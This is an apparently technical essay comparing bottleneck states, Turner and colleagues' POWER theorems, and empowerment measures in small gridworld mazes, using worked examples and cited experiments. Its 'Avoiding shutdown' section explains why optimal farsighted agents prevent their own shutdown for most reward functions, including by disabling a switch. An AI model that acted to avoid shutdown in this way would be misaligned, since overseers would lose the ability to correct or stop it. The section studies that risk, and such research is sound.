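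The theorem compares two ways of leaving the bottleneck s′ and does not establish whether the agent should go there. The sets of options it compares include policies that never reach s′, because a policy specifies an action for every state, including states the agent will not visit. If nearly all the valuable states came before the bottleneck, both actions at s′ would have an optimality probability close to 1, and the agent would usually avoid the bottleneck.

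In the one-way maze, both passages are bottlenecks in the ordinary sense, since every path to A uses the left passage and every path to B or C uses the right one. The theorem favours the right passage over the left because more dead ends lie beyond it, even though the left passage is just as unavoidable for an agent going to A. Being a bottleneck is therefore not enough to make a state a convergent instrumental goal.

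The draft's condition also excludes the standard example, the two-room maze. Theorem 6.6 requires the doorway to be a bottleneck for everything the agent can reach after stepping right from it. That includes the whole maze, since the agent can turn around and come back, and the same is true if it steps left. But an agent that starts in the left room can reach most of that room without using the doorway, so the doorway is a bottleneck for the right-hand room but not for the whole maze.

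Turner and colleagues knew that the condition was too strict. It requires that the states beyond one action not overlap with the states beyond the other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a small environment in the draft where both branches end in the same final state, even though the symmetry there suggests that one branch should be favoured. They conjectured that it would be enough if the agent could reach the combined set of states only by taking one of the two actions.

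The published version proves a result with this looser condition. In the second half of Proposition 6.9, the agent starts at the fork and must take a or a′ to reach the states beyond it. The proof relies on an appendix lemma whose title still mentions "state bottlenecks". In that lemma, as in the draft, the agent may start elsewhere and reach the fork later.

The proposition covers an agent already standing in the two-room doorway. The agent can leave only by going left or right, and a policy that goes right will do so again whenever it returns to the doorway. If the right-hand room is a mirror image of the left one with an extra column of cells, going right is optimal at least as often as going left for most goal distributions. The proposition doesn't cover an agent still inside the left room, since that agent can reach the room's other cells without passing through the doorway. The proposition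 therefore doesn't support the remark, in the same paper's survey of related work, that the bottlenecks found by Q-Cut are convergently instrumental. Supporting that remark would require comparing going to the doorway with staying away from it.

### Where farsighted agents end up

Matching options step for step matters less as γ approaches 1, because the time an agent takes to get somewhere becomes negligible compared with the time it spends there. Turner and colleagues therefore replace visit distributions with *recurrent state distributions*. These give the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state:

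$$\mathbf{d}=\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

Turning left in the one-way maze gives A a share of 1 and everything else a share of 0, however long the left passage is. If an agent ends up going around a loop of several states, the shares are spread over the loop.

Theorem 6.13 concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step. Let D and D′ be two sets of recurrent state distributions available from the start, where D contains a copy of D′. The theorem also requires that D and D′ share no states with the remaining non-dominated distributions, for the same reason that the draft excluded tunnels. Then, for most goal distributions, it is optimal to end up in D at least as often as in D′. Optimal agents therefore tend to end up in dead ends B or C more often than in A, and this would hold even if the right passage were a thousand cells long.

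The theorem predicts where the agent ends up, but not the route it takes. If the right-hand room of the two-room maze is larger, a farsighted agent that starts on the left will often settle on the right, and must cross the doorway to do so. The doorway is then useful because the good destinations lie beyond it. If the left-hand room is larger, the agent is more likely to stay there, although the doorway is just as narrow.

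Turner and colleagues also describe a "fork in the road", where two actions lead to separate sets of final states and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends to be optimal and to give the agent more POWER. They expect such forks to be fairly common where actions are irreversible.

A doorway that the agent can use in both directions is different. Proposition 5.5 states that if an agent can move between s and s′ in one step with certainty, in either direction, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

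$$\big|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\big|\le(c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

An agent in s can step to s′ and then do whatever it would have done had it started there. It loses at most the effect of one step's delay, which approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The same is true of an agent in s′ stepping to s.

The farthest cell in the left room is 15 steps from the doorway if the doorway is near the middle of the wall. With rewards between 0 and 1 and moves that always succeed, the bound over those steps adds up to a difference in POWER of at most 0.015 when γ is 0.999. A farsighted agent therefore gains almost no POWER by walking from the corner to the doorway. With the discount rate of 0.9 used in the early maze experiments, the bound is 0.1 per step, or 1.5 for the whole walk, which is uninformative because POWER must lie between 0 and 1 here.

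The draft gives an exact result for a completely short-sighted agent (γ = 0) whose moves always succeed. The agent's POWER depends only on how many different states it can be in after one step. If walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is, it has three possible next states from the doorway (left, right or staying put) and four from the cell beside it. With uniform rewards, POWER is therefore lower in the doorway (3/4) than in the cell beside it (4/5).

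Walking along a corridor can increase POWER at intermediate discount rates. The draft considers a one-way corridor in which the agent has no choices for ℓ steps before it reaches a state s_ℓ. The POWER at the start of the corridor is

$$\text{POWER}(s_0,\gamma)=(1-\gamma^{\ell})\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\gamma^{\ell}\,\text{POWER}(s_\ell,\gamma)$$

where E[X] is the average reward of a state. Let the corridor be ten steps long, the average reward 0.5, and the POWER at the far end 0.9. The start of the corridor has a POWER of about 0.64 if γ is 0.9, and about 0.86 if γ is 0.99. The impatient agent has a good deal to gain by getting to the end, while the farsighted one already has nearly all of it. In both cases POWER rises steadily towards the open end, so the middle of the corridor is never the most powerful place, although every journey passes through it.

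In the limit as γ approaches 1, no move can increase the agent's expected POWER, because the agent could already reach anything it can reach after the move. If it can stay where it is, staying preserves all its POWER. Seeking POWER therefore means choosing moves that lose as little of it as possible. The agent loses some POWER when it goes through a one-way door that puts a potentially best destination out of reach.

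### Avoiding shutdown

The draft applies this reasoning to shutdown in a small grid world adapted from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The grid has 11 states, one of which represents being switched off, and the agent can stay in any of them indefinitely. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a sufficiently farsighted agent avoids the shutdown state for 10/11 of reward functions. Turner and colleagues offer this as a reply to sceptics who point out that some reward function always makes shutdown optimal. Such reward functions exist, but they are a small minority under this goal distribution, and adding more final states makes them rarer.

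They then suppose that the agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent it. Preventing shutdown is still optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the prevention is, because a farsighted agent can ignore any finite delay.

The exact fraction depends on the assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed. The published paper drops that assumption and gives a weaker result as a corollary of Theorem 6.13. For any particular state, including shutdown, if the agent could stay forever in at least one other state, then under most goal distributions ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in that state.

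A search for bottlenecks would not normally produce avoiding shutdown as a subgoal, because avoiding shutdown is not a place on a route. But if the agent can prevent shutdown only by disabling the switch at a particular console, every path to the other ten final states runs through that console, so it is a bottleneck in the strictest sense. Going there is also a convergent instrumental goal, because optimal farsighted policies do so for 10/11 of reward functions.

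### When seeking POWER is a detour

More POWER does not always mean a higher optimality probability. In a counterexample from the published paper's appendix, an agent can move from its starting state to X or Y. From Y, it can move to either of two states where it can stay forever. From X, it can move to a third such state, or go to Y and then to either of the other two.

With uniform rewards and γ near 1, X has a POWER of 3/4, the expected best of three draws, and Y has 2/3, the expected best of two. But going to X is optimal only if the final state reachable only through X is the best of the three, which has probability 1/3. In the other cases the agent should go straight to Y, because passing through X would be a detour. This does not contradict Theorem 6.13, which compares the final states an agent might reach, not its first steps. The fork-in-the-road result would favour X if the two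 actions led to separate sets of final states, but here both final states reachable from Y are also reachable from X.

Counting paths gives the same answer as optimality probability here. An agent that knows which of the three places it wants will go straight to Y if it wants either of two of them, and to X if it wants the third. X would be better only for an agent that has not yet been given its goal.

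The draft contains another mismatch, unrelated to detours. When the agent is very impatient, with γ at 0.12, and high rewards are more common than low ones, the action that is more often optimal leads to strictly less POWER. More POWER means a higher average best obtainable score, and a few goals with large gains can raise that average without changing which action is best for most goals.

### Why POWER is not a graph measure

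Betweenness is easier to compute than POWER, which averages over all reward functions. However, Turner and colleagues consider several graph measures as replacements for POWER in the draft's appendix and reject them all. Counting the states that an agent can reach doesn't show whether it can stay in them. They compare two small environments in which the agent can reach the same states, but in one it has to leave a certain state after a single step. The agent has more control in the other environment, where it can choose the state with the higher reward and stay there. They also object to empowerment, partly because it requires an arbitrary choice of time horizon.

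They also claim that no measure of graph centrality is suitable, but they discuss only degree and closeness centrality, not betweenness, which matters most for bottlenecks. Degree centrality is the number of connections a state has, so it ignores everything beyond the next step. Closeness centrality measures how near a state is to the others, but not how much control it gives over the future.

The one-way maze shows that a state with higher betweenness can have lower POWER. Nothing leads into the junction, so no path between two other cells crosses it and its betweenness is 0. The right passage lies on the paths from the junction to B and to C, so its betweenness is 2. Yet for a farsighted agent the junction has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. This is possible because betweenness depends on the paths into a state as well as those out of it, while POWER depends only on what the agent can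 do from that state onwards.

POWER is less suitable for an agent that is still learning, because it is calculated as if the agent acts optimally for every goal. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win. In their formal example, the left branch leads to two final states that are easy to find, while the right branch leads to three, two of which require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. The right branch has more POWER, but an agent that explores at random will in practice be able to do more from the left one.

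The draft therefore defines a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. This version can increase as the agent's knowledge improves, even if the environment stays the same. At the start of the example, with uniform rewards and γ near 1, it is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can reach the three easy final states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five.

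Learning a doorway option produces a gain of this second kind. The ordinary POWER of every cell stays the same, because the maze has not changed, but the agent knows how to achieve more goals in it.

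## Do bottleneck states have high empowerment?

Unlike POWER, which depends on the goal distribution, empowerment uses no goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions can change what it later observes. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. A doorway seems similarly useful because it gives access to two rooms. Whether it has high empowerment depends on the calculation's time horizon and on which outcomes count as different.

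### Counting reachable states

In information theory, a channel has an input and an output, and its *capacity* is the largest amount of information that the output can carry about the input. For empowerment, the input is a sequence of n actions that the agent takes from state s, and the output is the state it observes at the end:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid S_0=s)$$

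Here I is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. If every action sequence leads to the same state, empowerment is 0, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to the agent's death.

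When actions always have the same effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can be in after n steps. With base-2 logarithms, eight reachable states give 3 bits. When actions have random effects, two action sequences with overlapping outcomes count as fewer than two separate options.

In the early maze experiments the agent could move in four directions or do nothing, so n-step empowerment was the logarithm of the number of cells within n steps. With the same five actions in the two-room maze, the doorway compares as follows with a cell near the middle of the left room, five steps away from it:

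| Steps ahead | Reachable from the doorway | Reachable from the middle of the left room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells (1.58 bits) | 5 cells (2.32 bits) |
| 5 | 51 cells (5.67 bits) | 60 cells (5.91 bits) |
| 10 | 151 cells (7.24 bits) | 126 cells (6.98 bits) |
| 30 | 201 cells (7.65 bits) | 201 cells (7.65 bits) |

With a horizon of one step, the doorway ties with the corners for the lowest empowerment in the maze. At ten steps it has the highest. At thirty steps the agent can get from any cell to any other, so all the values are equal. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. The doorway has the highest empowerment only when the horizon is long enough to reach well into both rooms but too short to cover the whole maze.

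### Early evidence

Klyubin and colleagues calculated 5-step empowerment in a 10-by-10 walled maze. It ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, even though the calculation covered only five steps.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv followed this up in 2008 by comparing empowerment with closeness centrality in a grid containing a pushable box and in random networks where a few nodes have very many connections. The two measures correlated strongly, except when the box was too far away for the agent to reach within the horizon. Salge and colleagues say nobody knows how generally the correlation holds.

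These results concern closeness, and a state can be close to all the others without being a bottleneck, like the centre of an open hall. The doorway of the two-room maze happens to be both a bottleneck and the cell with the lowest average distance to the others, at 8 steps.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, discuss "gateways", which are nearer to bottlenecks. These are places that give access to parts of the state space that the agent can't enter from most other states. Their example is a taxi on a 5×5 grid that has to pick up a passenger at one marked location and deliver the passenger to another. In their calculations, 3-step empowerment was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners, but it also rose where the passenger was waiting and in cells up to two steps away. Once the passenger was in the car, it rose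 around the destination instead.

These are the subgoals a designer would choose, and the calculation used no reward. But empowerment rises at the destination partly because the simulation ends the episode after a successful delivery and returns the taxi to the centre of the grid. Jung and colleagues also warn that empowerment will typically detect a gateway only if the gateway is within the horizon. Most of their experiments use continuous tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, which contain no gateways.

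### Potential and effective empowerment

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) aims to prove the link between empowerment and central states that earlier work had only observed. It changes the definition of empowerment in two ways. The input to the channel is now a skill z, a policy that can react to events, instead of a list of actions fixed in advance. The output is the agent's state S₊ at a random stopping time, where the agent continues after each step with probability γ. The distribution of S₊ is the visit distribution used in the power-seeking theorems, multiplied by 1−γ so that it sums to 1.

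*Potential empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi,\;p(z)} I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid S_0=s_0)$$

*Effective empowerment* is the same mutual information for one particular set of skills, without taking the maximum. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. A hiker seeking potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one exercising effective empowerment picks a trail and walks down it. Most methods that learn skills by maximising mutual information optimise effective empowerment from a fixed starting state. They can teach an agent many distinct skills without ever moving it to a state with higher potential empowerment.

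Their Theorem 4.1 expresses potential empowerment as a kind of radius:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

𝒫(s₀) is the set of distributions over future states that the agent can bring about from s₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(p‖q), the sum of p log(p/q) over the states, measures how far p is from q. By the theorem, if we choose q to make its distance from the farthest distribution in 𝒫(s₀) as small as possible, that distance is the empowerment of s₀. The best skills all produce distributions at exactly this distance from q.

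In the one-way maze from the previous section, a farsighted agent at the junction can commit to any of three dead ends. The best q gives each dead end a probability of 1/3, so each future is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, away from q. The same calculation gives 1 bit for the right passage, which leads to two dead ends, and 0 bits for the left passage, which leads to one. The three states rank in the same order by POWER.

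The "centre" in this theorem is q, a mixture of possible futures, and every starting state has one. Ji and colleagues call a state central when its radius is large, meaning that very different futures are open to the agent there. Such a state need not lie between other states. In the one-way maze, the junction has the largest radius but a betweenness of 0.

### A lemma about hitting times

Lemma 4.2 of the same paper has the title "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states". Its formula is

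$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\mathbb{E}[H(s_0\to s_+)]-\log\mathbb{E}[H(s_0\to s_+\mid z)]\big]$$

H(s₀→s₊), described as a hitting time, is the number of attempts, rather than steps, until an attempt ends at s₊. In each attempt, the agent starts at s₀, draws a skill at random and follows it until the stopping time. The second term is the same count for an agent that always uses skill z.

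An event with probability p takes 1/p independent attempts on average. Substituting this into the formula turns the difference of logarithms into log[p(s₊|z)/p(s₊)], whose average is, by definition, the mutual information. At the junction, an agent that picks its skill at random needs three attempts on average to end in a given dead end, while one that always uses the right skill needs one. The difference in logarithms is again 1.58 bits.

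The lemma is correct, but it holds for every state in every finite MDP, including a cell in the corner of a room. It doesn't define a bottleneck or compare bottlenecks with other states, so it can't establish the claim in its title. An appendix gives a second version in which the agent draws a new skill wherever it stopped instead of returning to s₀. This version also follows directly from the definitions. It expresses a related form of empowerment as a reduction in temporal distance, a measure of travel time that also works in continuous spaces.

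The link between empowerment and bottlenecks is an interpretation. Ji and colleagues reason that an agent at a bottleneck has to commit to different skills to reach different regions quickly, so its choice of skill makes a large difference there. They support this with two eight-by-eight grids, each divided by a wall with one door. When the door is in the middle of the wall, it has high empowerment even at γ = 0.5, where the agent stops after one step on average. When the door is at the end of the wall, empowerment at γ = 0.5 is highest in the middle of each half. At γ = 0.95, where the agent stops after 19 steps on average, it is highest at the door.

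This agrees with the step counts for the two-room maze, where the doorway overtook the middle of the room as the horizon grew. However, both grids have a large region on either side of a short opening, which is the most favourable case. The paper maps empowerment but doesn't compare the maps with betweenness or any other bottleneck measure.

Suppose the doorway of the two-room maze becomes a corridor 21 cells long. Its middle cell is still a bottleneck, but within ten steps an agent there can reach only the 21 cells of the corridor, while an agent in the middle of the left room can reach 106. At 25 steps the order reverses, because the middle of the corridor is then the only cell from which the agent can reach the entire maze. The title of the lemma is therefore true of some bottlenecks at some horizons, and the horizon has to be long enough for the agent to reach what lies beyond the bottleneck.

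### Fetching a key

Ji and colleagues also built a five-by-five grid that resembles the key game McGovern and Barto mention. A hallway runs down the middle. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway and can pick up a key at the top, which lets it enter the areas on either side. The researchers used potential empowerment as the reward, with γ at 0.99. The trained agent went up the hallway, picked up the key, then walked back to the centre of the grid and stayed there.

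The agent could have gone straight to the same central cell without the key and been just as close to everything in the physical layout, but with the key it could reach far more places from there. This is a small model of acquiring a resource, something that Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents with many different goals to do.

A bottleneck can differ from the state with the highest empowerment. The agent can get the key only at the top of the hallway, so every path to the side areas includes picking it up there, which makes the pickup a strict bottleneck. But the agent leaves as soon as it has the key, because its empowerment is highest when it holds the key at the centre of the grid.

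The experiment doesn't show that agents with other rewards would fetch the key, because an agent whose goal is in the hallway has no use for it. Whether fetching the key is a convergent instrumental goal depends on how many of the possible goals lie in the side areas.

### Does empowerment help an agent earn rewards?

Salge and colleagues proposed as a hypothesis that maximising empowerment is useful for a range of goals. Theorem 4.3 of *The Geometry of Empowerment* partly confirms it. Suppose an agent at s₀ has learned a set of skills and then receives a reward function drawn at random. It looks for the skill with the highest expected reward. Averaged over reward functions, its result satisfies

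$$J(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z\,\mathbb{E}[r(S_+)\mid s_0,z]\Big]\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.8$$

The right-hand side is about half the mutual information, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). J resembles the second version of POWER in Turner and colleagues' 2020 draft, since it averages the best score the agent can get from policies it already knows. The theorem therefore connects empowerment to a quantity that does involve goals. It assumes a finite number of states and goals in which each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on 0.

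The proof compares each skill with the average of all the skills. If the skills lead to very different futures, some of them will usually score clearly above the average on a random reward, so an agent gains more reward by choosing among them. High mutual information guarantees that the futures differ by at least a certain amount.

This is only a lower bound, so the state with more empowerment can still be the worse place to wait for a reward. Ji and colleagues give an example with two starting states. From the first, two skills always lead to two different end states, for an empowerment of 1 bit. From the second, three skills aim at three end states, but each skill reaches its target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two end states with probability 7/60. These errors reduce the empowerment to 0.57 bits. The average best reward is still higher from the second state, at 0.95 against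 0.80.

That comparison relies on a scaling convention that gives rewards a larger variance when there are more end states. If all five end states have rewards of equal variance, the second state averages 0.55 against 0.56 for the first, and the reversal disappears. It returns if the second state is slightly more reliable. For example, if each skill reaches its own target with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the second state averages 0.59 against 0.56, with an empowerment of only 0.66 bits. The reversal can therefore occur without the scaling convention, although the published numbers exaggerate it.

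In continuous spaces the gap can be arbitrarily large. If a robot arm can put a cup in any of a thousand distinguishable positions, all within a millimetre of one another, it has almost 10 bits of control over where the cup goes, but hardly anyone would care which position it chose. By Proposition G.2, if K end states lie within a distance ε of some point, and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, then the skills' expected rewards differ by at most 2γε however large K is, while the mutual information, γ log K, grows without limit as K increases.

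The guarantee also weakens when the goal distribution is uneven, because its lower bound is proportional to the square root of the rewards' smallest variance in any direction. Ji and colleagues construct a case where the agent has arbitrarily high empowerment but gains nothing from it, because the rewards vary only in ways that affect all its skills equally.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, reach a similar conclusion about a robot meant to empower a person. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment may offer them an interface with a huge number of irrelevant settings rather than one that lets them attain every goal they might have. In simulated random environments, empowerment correlated with a measure of how reliably the person could attain their goals, but the same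 state ranked best on both measures only about half the time.

### Horizons and end states

Turner and colleagues object to empowerment as a measure of power for two reasons. First, someone has to choose the number of steps n, since the agent's preferences don't determine it. Second, empowerment doesn't always converge as n grows. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even. POWER uses the agent's discount rate instead of n, and it does converge.

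The second objection is that n-step empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent passes through one of two intermediate states and then settles in one of two final states. In one environment, the intermediate state determines the final one. In another, the agent can choose the two independently. Empowerment is 1 bit in both environments at every horizon, although the second agent has more control. If one intermediate state and one final state carry rewards, only the second agent can collect both regardless of which states they are.

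The discounted definition used by Ji and colleagues resolves the first objection but not the second. Its random stopping time replaces n with γ, and averaging over many possible stopping times removes the dependence on whether the number of steps is odd or even. But the channel's output is still a single state, and a calculation for the two environments just described gives them equal potential empowerment for every γ. Letting skills react to events doesn't change this, because nothing in either environment is random.

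Turner and colleagues concede that one could repair empowerment by measuring the information that actions carry about whole trajectories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of this kind. The agent can choose each action in response to everything that has happened so far, and the output is the full sequence of states. When actions have deterministic effects, this measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. It correctly gives 1 bit in the first environment and 2 bits in the second. But it covers a fixed window of T steps, so the problem of choosing a horizon returns.

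Counting trajectories also lowers the doorway's empowerment relative to the middle of a room. In the two-room maze, an agent in the doorway has 13 possible two-step trajectories, and an agent in the middle of a room has 25. The doorway also has fewer trajectories for every longer window, because an agent that starts there has fewer choices on its first steps. Under the original definition, the doorway overtook the middle of a room at ten steps because it gave access to more end states. Counting trajectories therefore makes empowerment a better measure of control but weakens its connection to bottlenecks.

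### Subgoals from an empowerment objective

A method can also use empowerment to find subgoals without choosing the states where empowerment is highest. Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *IR-VIC*, train an agent to have a varied set of options while relying on them as little as possible. In simplified form, the agent maximises

$$I(\Omega;S_f)-\beta\sum_t I(\Omega;A_t\mid S_t)$$

where Ω is the option the agent is following, S_f is the state where the option ends, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is effective empowerment, and rewards options that end in different places. The second penalises the agent at every step for letting its action depend on which option it is following. The agent learns to behave in the same way under all its options wherever it can. At some states it can't, because different options require different actions there. Modhe and colleagues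 take those states as subgoals.

The penalised information, summed over a trajectory, is provably at least as large as the empowerment. So an agent that can determine where it ends up must make choices that depend on its option somewhere along the way. The subgoals are the places where those choices are concentrated. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* has a similar idea, but it uses goals supplied from outside instead of the agent's own options.

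To test the subgoals, Modhe and colleagues trained the agent's options in a two-room grid, then gave a new agent a bonus for visiting similar states in mazes of six larger rooms. The new agent could see only part of its surroundings and earned a reward for reaching a goal in the last room. It succeeded in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 90.9% for InfoBot, a similar method that needs goals during its initial training. That difference is not much larger than the standard error of each figure, 1.2 points. With a bonus based only on how rarely the agent had visited a state, the success rate was 86.8%.

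Modhe and colleagues also tried giving the agent an extra bonus for reaching hand-picked corners and doorways. It succeeded in 85.9% of attempts, no better than with the visit count alone. Including the corners may have hurt performance, so this result doesn't show that doorways are poor subgoals. In the easier five-room mazes, the agent succeeded in 99.7% of attempts with the visit count alone, so better subgoals could barely improve its success rate.

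IR-VIC uses an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much information one part of a system can pass to another. This is different from a bottleneck state. It limits what the policy can learn about the current option, and the same limit would apply in an open field with no walls. Modhe and colleagues distinguish their subgoals, which depend on what the agent can observe and do, from bottleneck states, which come from how the environment is connected.

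## When do bottleneck, POWER and empowerment measures disagree?

A maze with seven states is small enough to work out all three measures by hand. The maze, its variants and their numbers are original to this text. The left room contains states L1, L2 and L3, and the right room contains R1, R2 and R3. The agent can step between any two states in the same room. The seventh state, the door D, connects L3 to R1. Moves always succeed and work in both directions, and the agent may stay where it is. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

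### Seven states and a door

Every path between the rooms goes through D, which separates three states from three others, so its betweenness is 3 × 3 = 9. This counts each pair once, while the earlier figures for the two-room maze counted both directions. L3 separates L1 and L2 from the other four states, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8, as does R1. The remaining four states score 0. D is a local maximum, unlike the doorway in Şimşek and Barto's two-room grid, so their method would make it a subgoal.

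| | D | L3 or R1 | L1, L2, R2 or R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Reachable in 1 step | 3 states (1.58 bits) | 4 states (2 bits) | 3 states (1.58 bits) |
| Reachable in 2 steps | 7 states (2.81 bits) | 5 states (2.32 bits) | 4 states (2 bits) |
| Reachable in 3 steps | 7 states (2.81 bits) | 7 states (2.81 bits) | 5 states (2.32 bits) |
| Reachable in 4 steps | 7 states (2.81 bits) | 7 states (2.81 bits) | 7 states (2.81 bits) |
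| POWER at γ = 0 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| POWER as γ approaches 1 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |

Empowerment is given in bits. L3 and R1 have the highest empowerment at one step, and the door has the highest at two steps. At four steps, all the states have the same empowerment.

POWER changes in a similar way. At γ = 0, L3 has a POWER of 4/5 and the door has 3/4, just as the cell beside the doorway had more POWER than the doorway in the two-room maze. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every state approaches 7/8, the expected maximum of seven draws.

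Just below that limit, the journey still has a small cost. The agent walks to the best state and stays there, but on the way it collects the lower rewards of the states it passes through. The best of seven draws averages 7/8 and the other six average half of that, so each state on the way costs the agent 7/16 on average. Starting from the door, it passes through no other state if the best state is D, L3 or R1, and through one if it is any of the other four. That is an average of 4/7 of a state. The average is 5/7 from L3 and 9/7 from L1. Multiplying by 7/16 gives the approximate amount by which POWER falls short of 7/8:

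$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-\gamma)\ \text{at D},\qquad \tfrac{5}{16}(1-\gamma)\ \text{at L3},\qquad \tfrac{9}{16}(1-\gamma)\ \text{at L1}$$

The door therefore has the most POWER for a farsighted agent, but its lead over L3 is only about 0.00006 when γ is 0.999. It leads because it has the lowest average distance to the other states, not because paths cross it.

All three measures therefore favour the door only at intermediate horizons. Ji and colleagues found a similar shift towards the door in one of their grids when they raised γ.

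Betweenness has no horizon, but it depends on where the agent starts. If the agent is in L1 and its goal is one of the other six states, L3 lies on the way to four of them, the door to three and R1 to two. The door ranks first only when we average over all starting states, because agents that start on the right need it too. An agent with a fixed starting point should value the first unavoidable state on its route most, since it needs that state for the most goals.

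Optimality probability agrees with the count from L1. A farsighted agent in L1 should step to L3 if the best state is L3 or anything beyond it, which holds for 5/7 of reward functions. Stepping to L2 and staying put are each optimal for 1/7. L3 is therefore a clear convergent instrumental goal for this agent, even though going there does not increase its POWER in the limit or its empowerment at horizons of four or more steps.

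### What the agent can perceive

Empowerment also depends on which outcomes the agent can tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe early experiments in a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent could push the box and perceive where it was, its 5-step empowerment was higher near the box, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. If it could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was the same everywhere. A box the agent couldn't push reduced empowerment nearby by blocking its movement, whether or not the agent could perceive the box.

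A similar change to the seven-state maze gives the door the highest empowerment, even at the shortest horizon. Suppose the agent can perceive only whether it is in the left room, the right room or the doorway. In one step, it can then produce three distinguishable outcomes from D (1.58 bits), two from L3 (1 bit) and one from L1 (0 bits).

The same calculation shows a problem with treating zero empowerment as equivalent to death, as Salge and colleagues do. An agent in L1 has zero one-step empowerment because its choices have no effect that it can perceive within one step, but it can still move around the room and leave it two steps later.

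### POWER in larger mazes

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) mapped POWER in larger grids in a series of posts on instrumental convergence. They drew each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, as in the seven-state maze. They used value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to calculate the best score an agent could get from each cell, and averaged each cell's score over many reward functions.

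In their simplest environment, an open three-by-three grid, the centre had the most POWER. The centre is at most two steps from any other cell, while opposite corners are four steps apart. The centre also has the highest one-step empowerment, since the agent can reach five cells from there, counting the centre itself. Its betweenness is the highest too, at 10⅔ when each pair of cells is counted once, compared with 5 for the middle of each side and 1⅓ for each corner. All three measures therefore agree on the centre, although it is not a strict bottleneck because the agent can always go around it.

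In a maze of corridors, junctions and dead ends, a very short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01) had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. POWER was roughly the same at every cell of the same type. For a farsighted agent (γ = 0.99), POWER was highest in a small group of cells near the centre of the maze.

Harris and Suo illustrate the change with two junctions where the agent can move in three directions or stay put. One is at least ten steps from the bottom right corner, while the other is within seven steps of every cell. The two have about the same POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the second has more for the farsighted one. Harris and Suo found the same pattern in an irregular grid of 220 cells. Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, later released the code for these experiments as a tool called POWERplay.

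Harris and Suo conclude that instrumental value "concentrates" into fewer states as the horizon grows, and they cautiously suggest that farsighted agents might compete for those states. However, each map's colours run from its lowest POWER to its highest, so they show how the cells rank but not how much they differ. Harris and Suo say in a footnote that the comparison is relative.

The absolute differences in POWER are smaller for the farsighted agent. When γ is 0.99 and moves always succeed, neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01 (Turner and colleagues, Proposition 5.5), so no cell can have more than 0.07 less POWER than the junction that is within seven steps of every cell. When γ is close to 0, a dead end has two possible next states and a POWER of about 2/3, while a three-way junction has four and a POWER of about 4/5, a difference of 0.13. The farsighted agent has fewer top-ranked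 cells to choose from, but it gains less by moving to one. This weakens the argument that such agents would compete for central cells, at least in mazes where they can always turn back.

Harris and Suo didn't calculate betweenness, but the corridors in their mazes can be used for a rough comparison. If a corridor is the only link between two parts of a maze, every cell along it is a bottleneck. For the short-sighted agent, such a cell has less POWER than any junction, even one that leads only to dead ends. Raising γ brings the POWER ranking closer to the bottleneck ranking only if the corridor is near the centre of the maze.

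In one of their experiments with two agents, a bottleneck was valuable for a reason that none of these measures capture. If one agent was in a dead-end corridor, the other could trap it by standing at the entrance. Being able to do this increased the second agent's POWER, even though blocking the entrance would restrict its own movements and, in the case Harris describes, it preferred to keep its options open.

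### Does POWER rise on the way to a goal?

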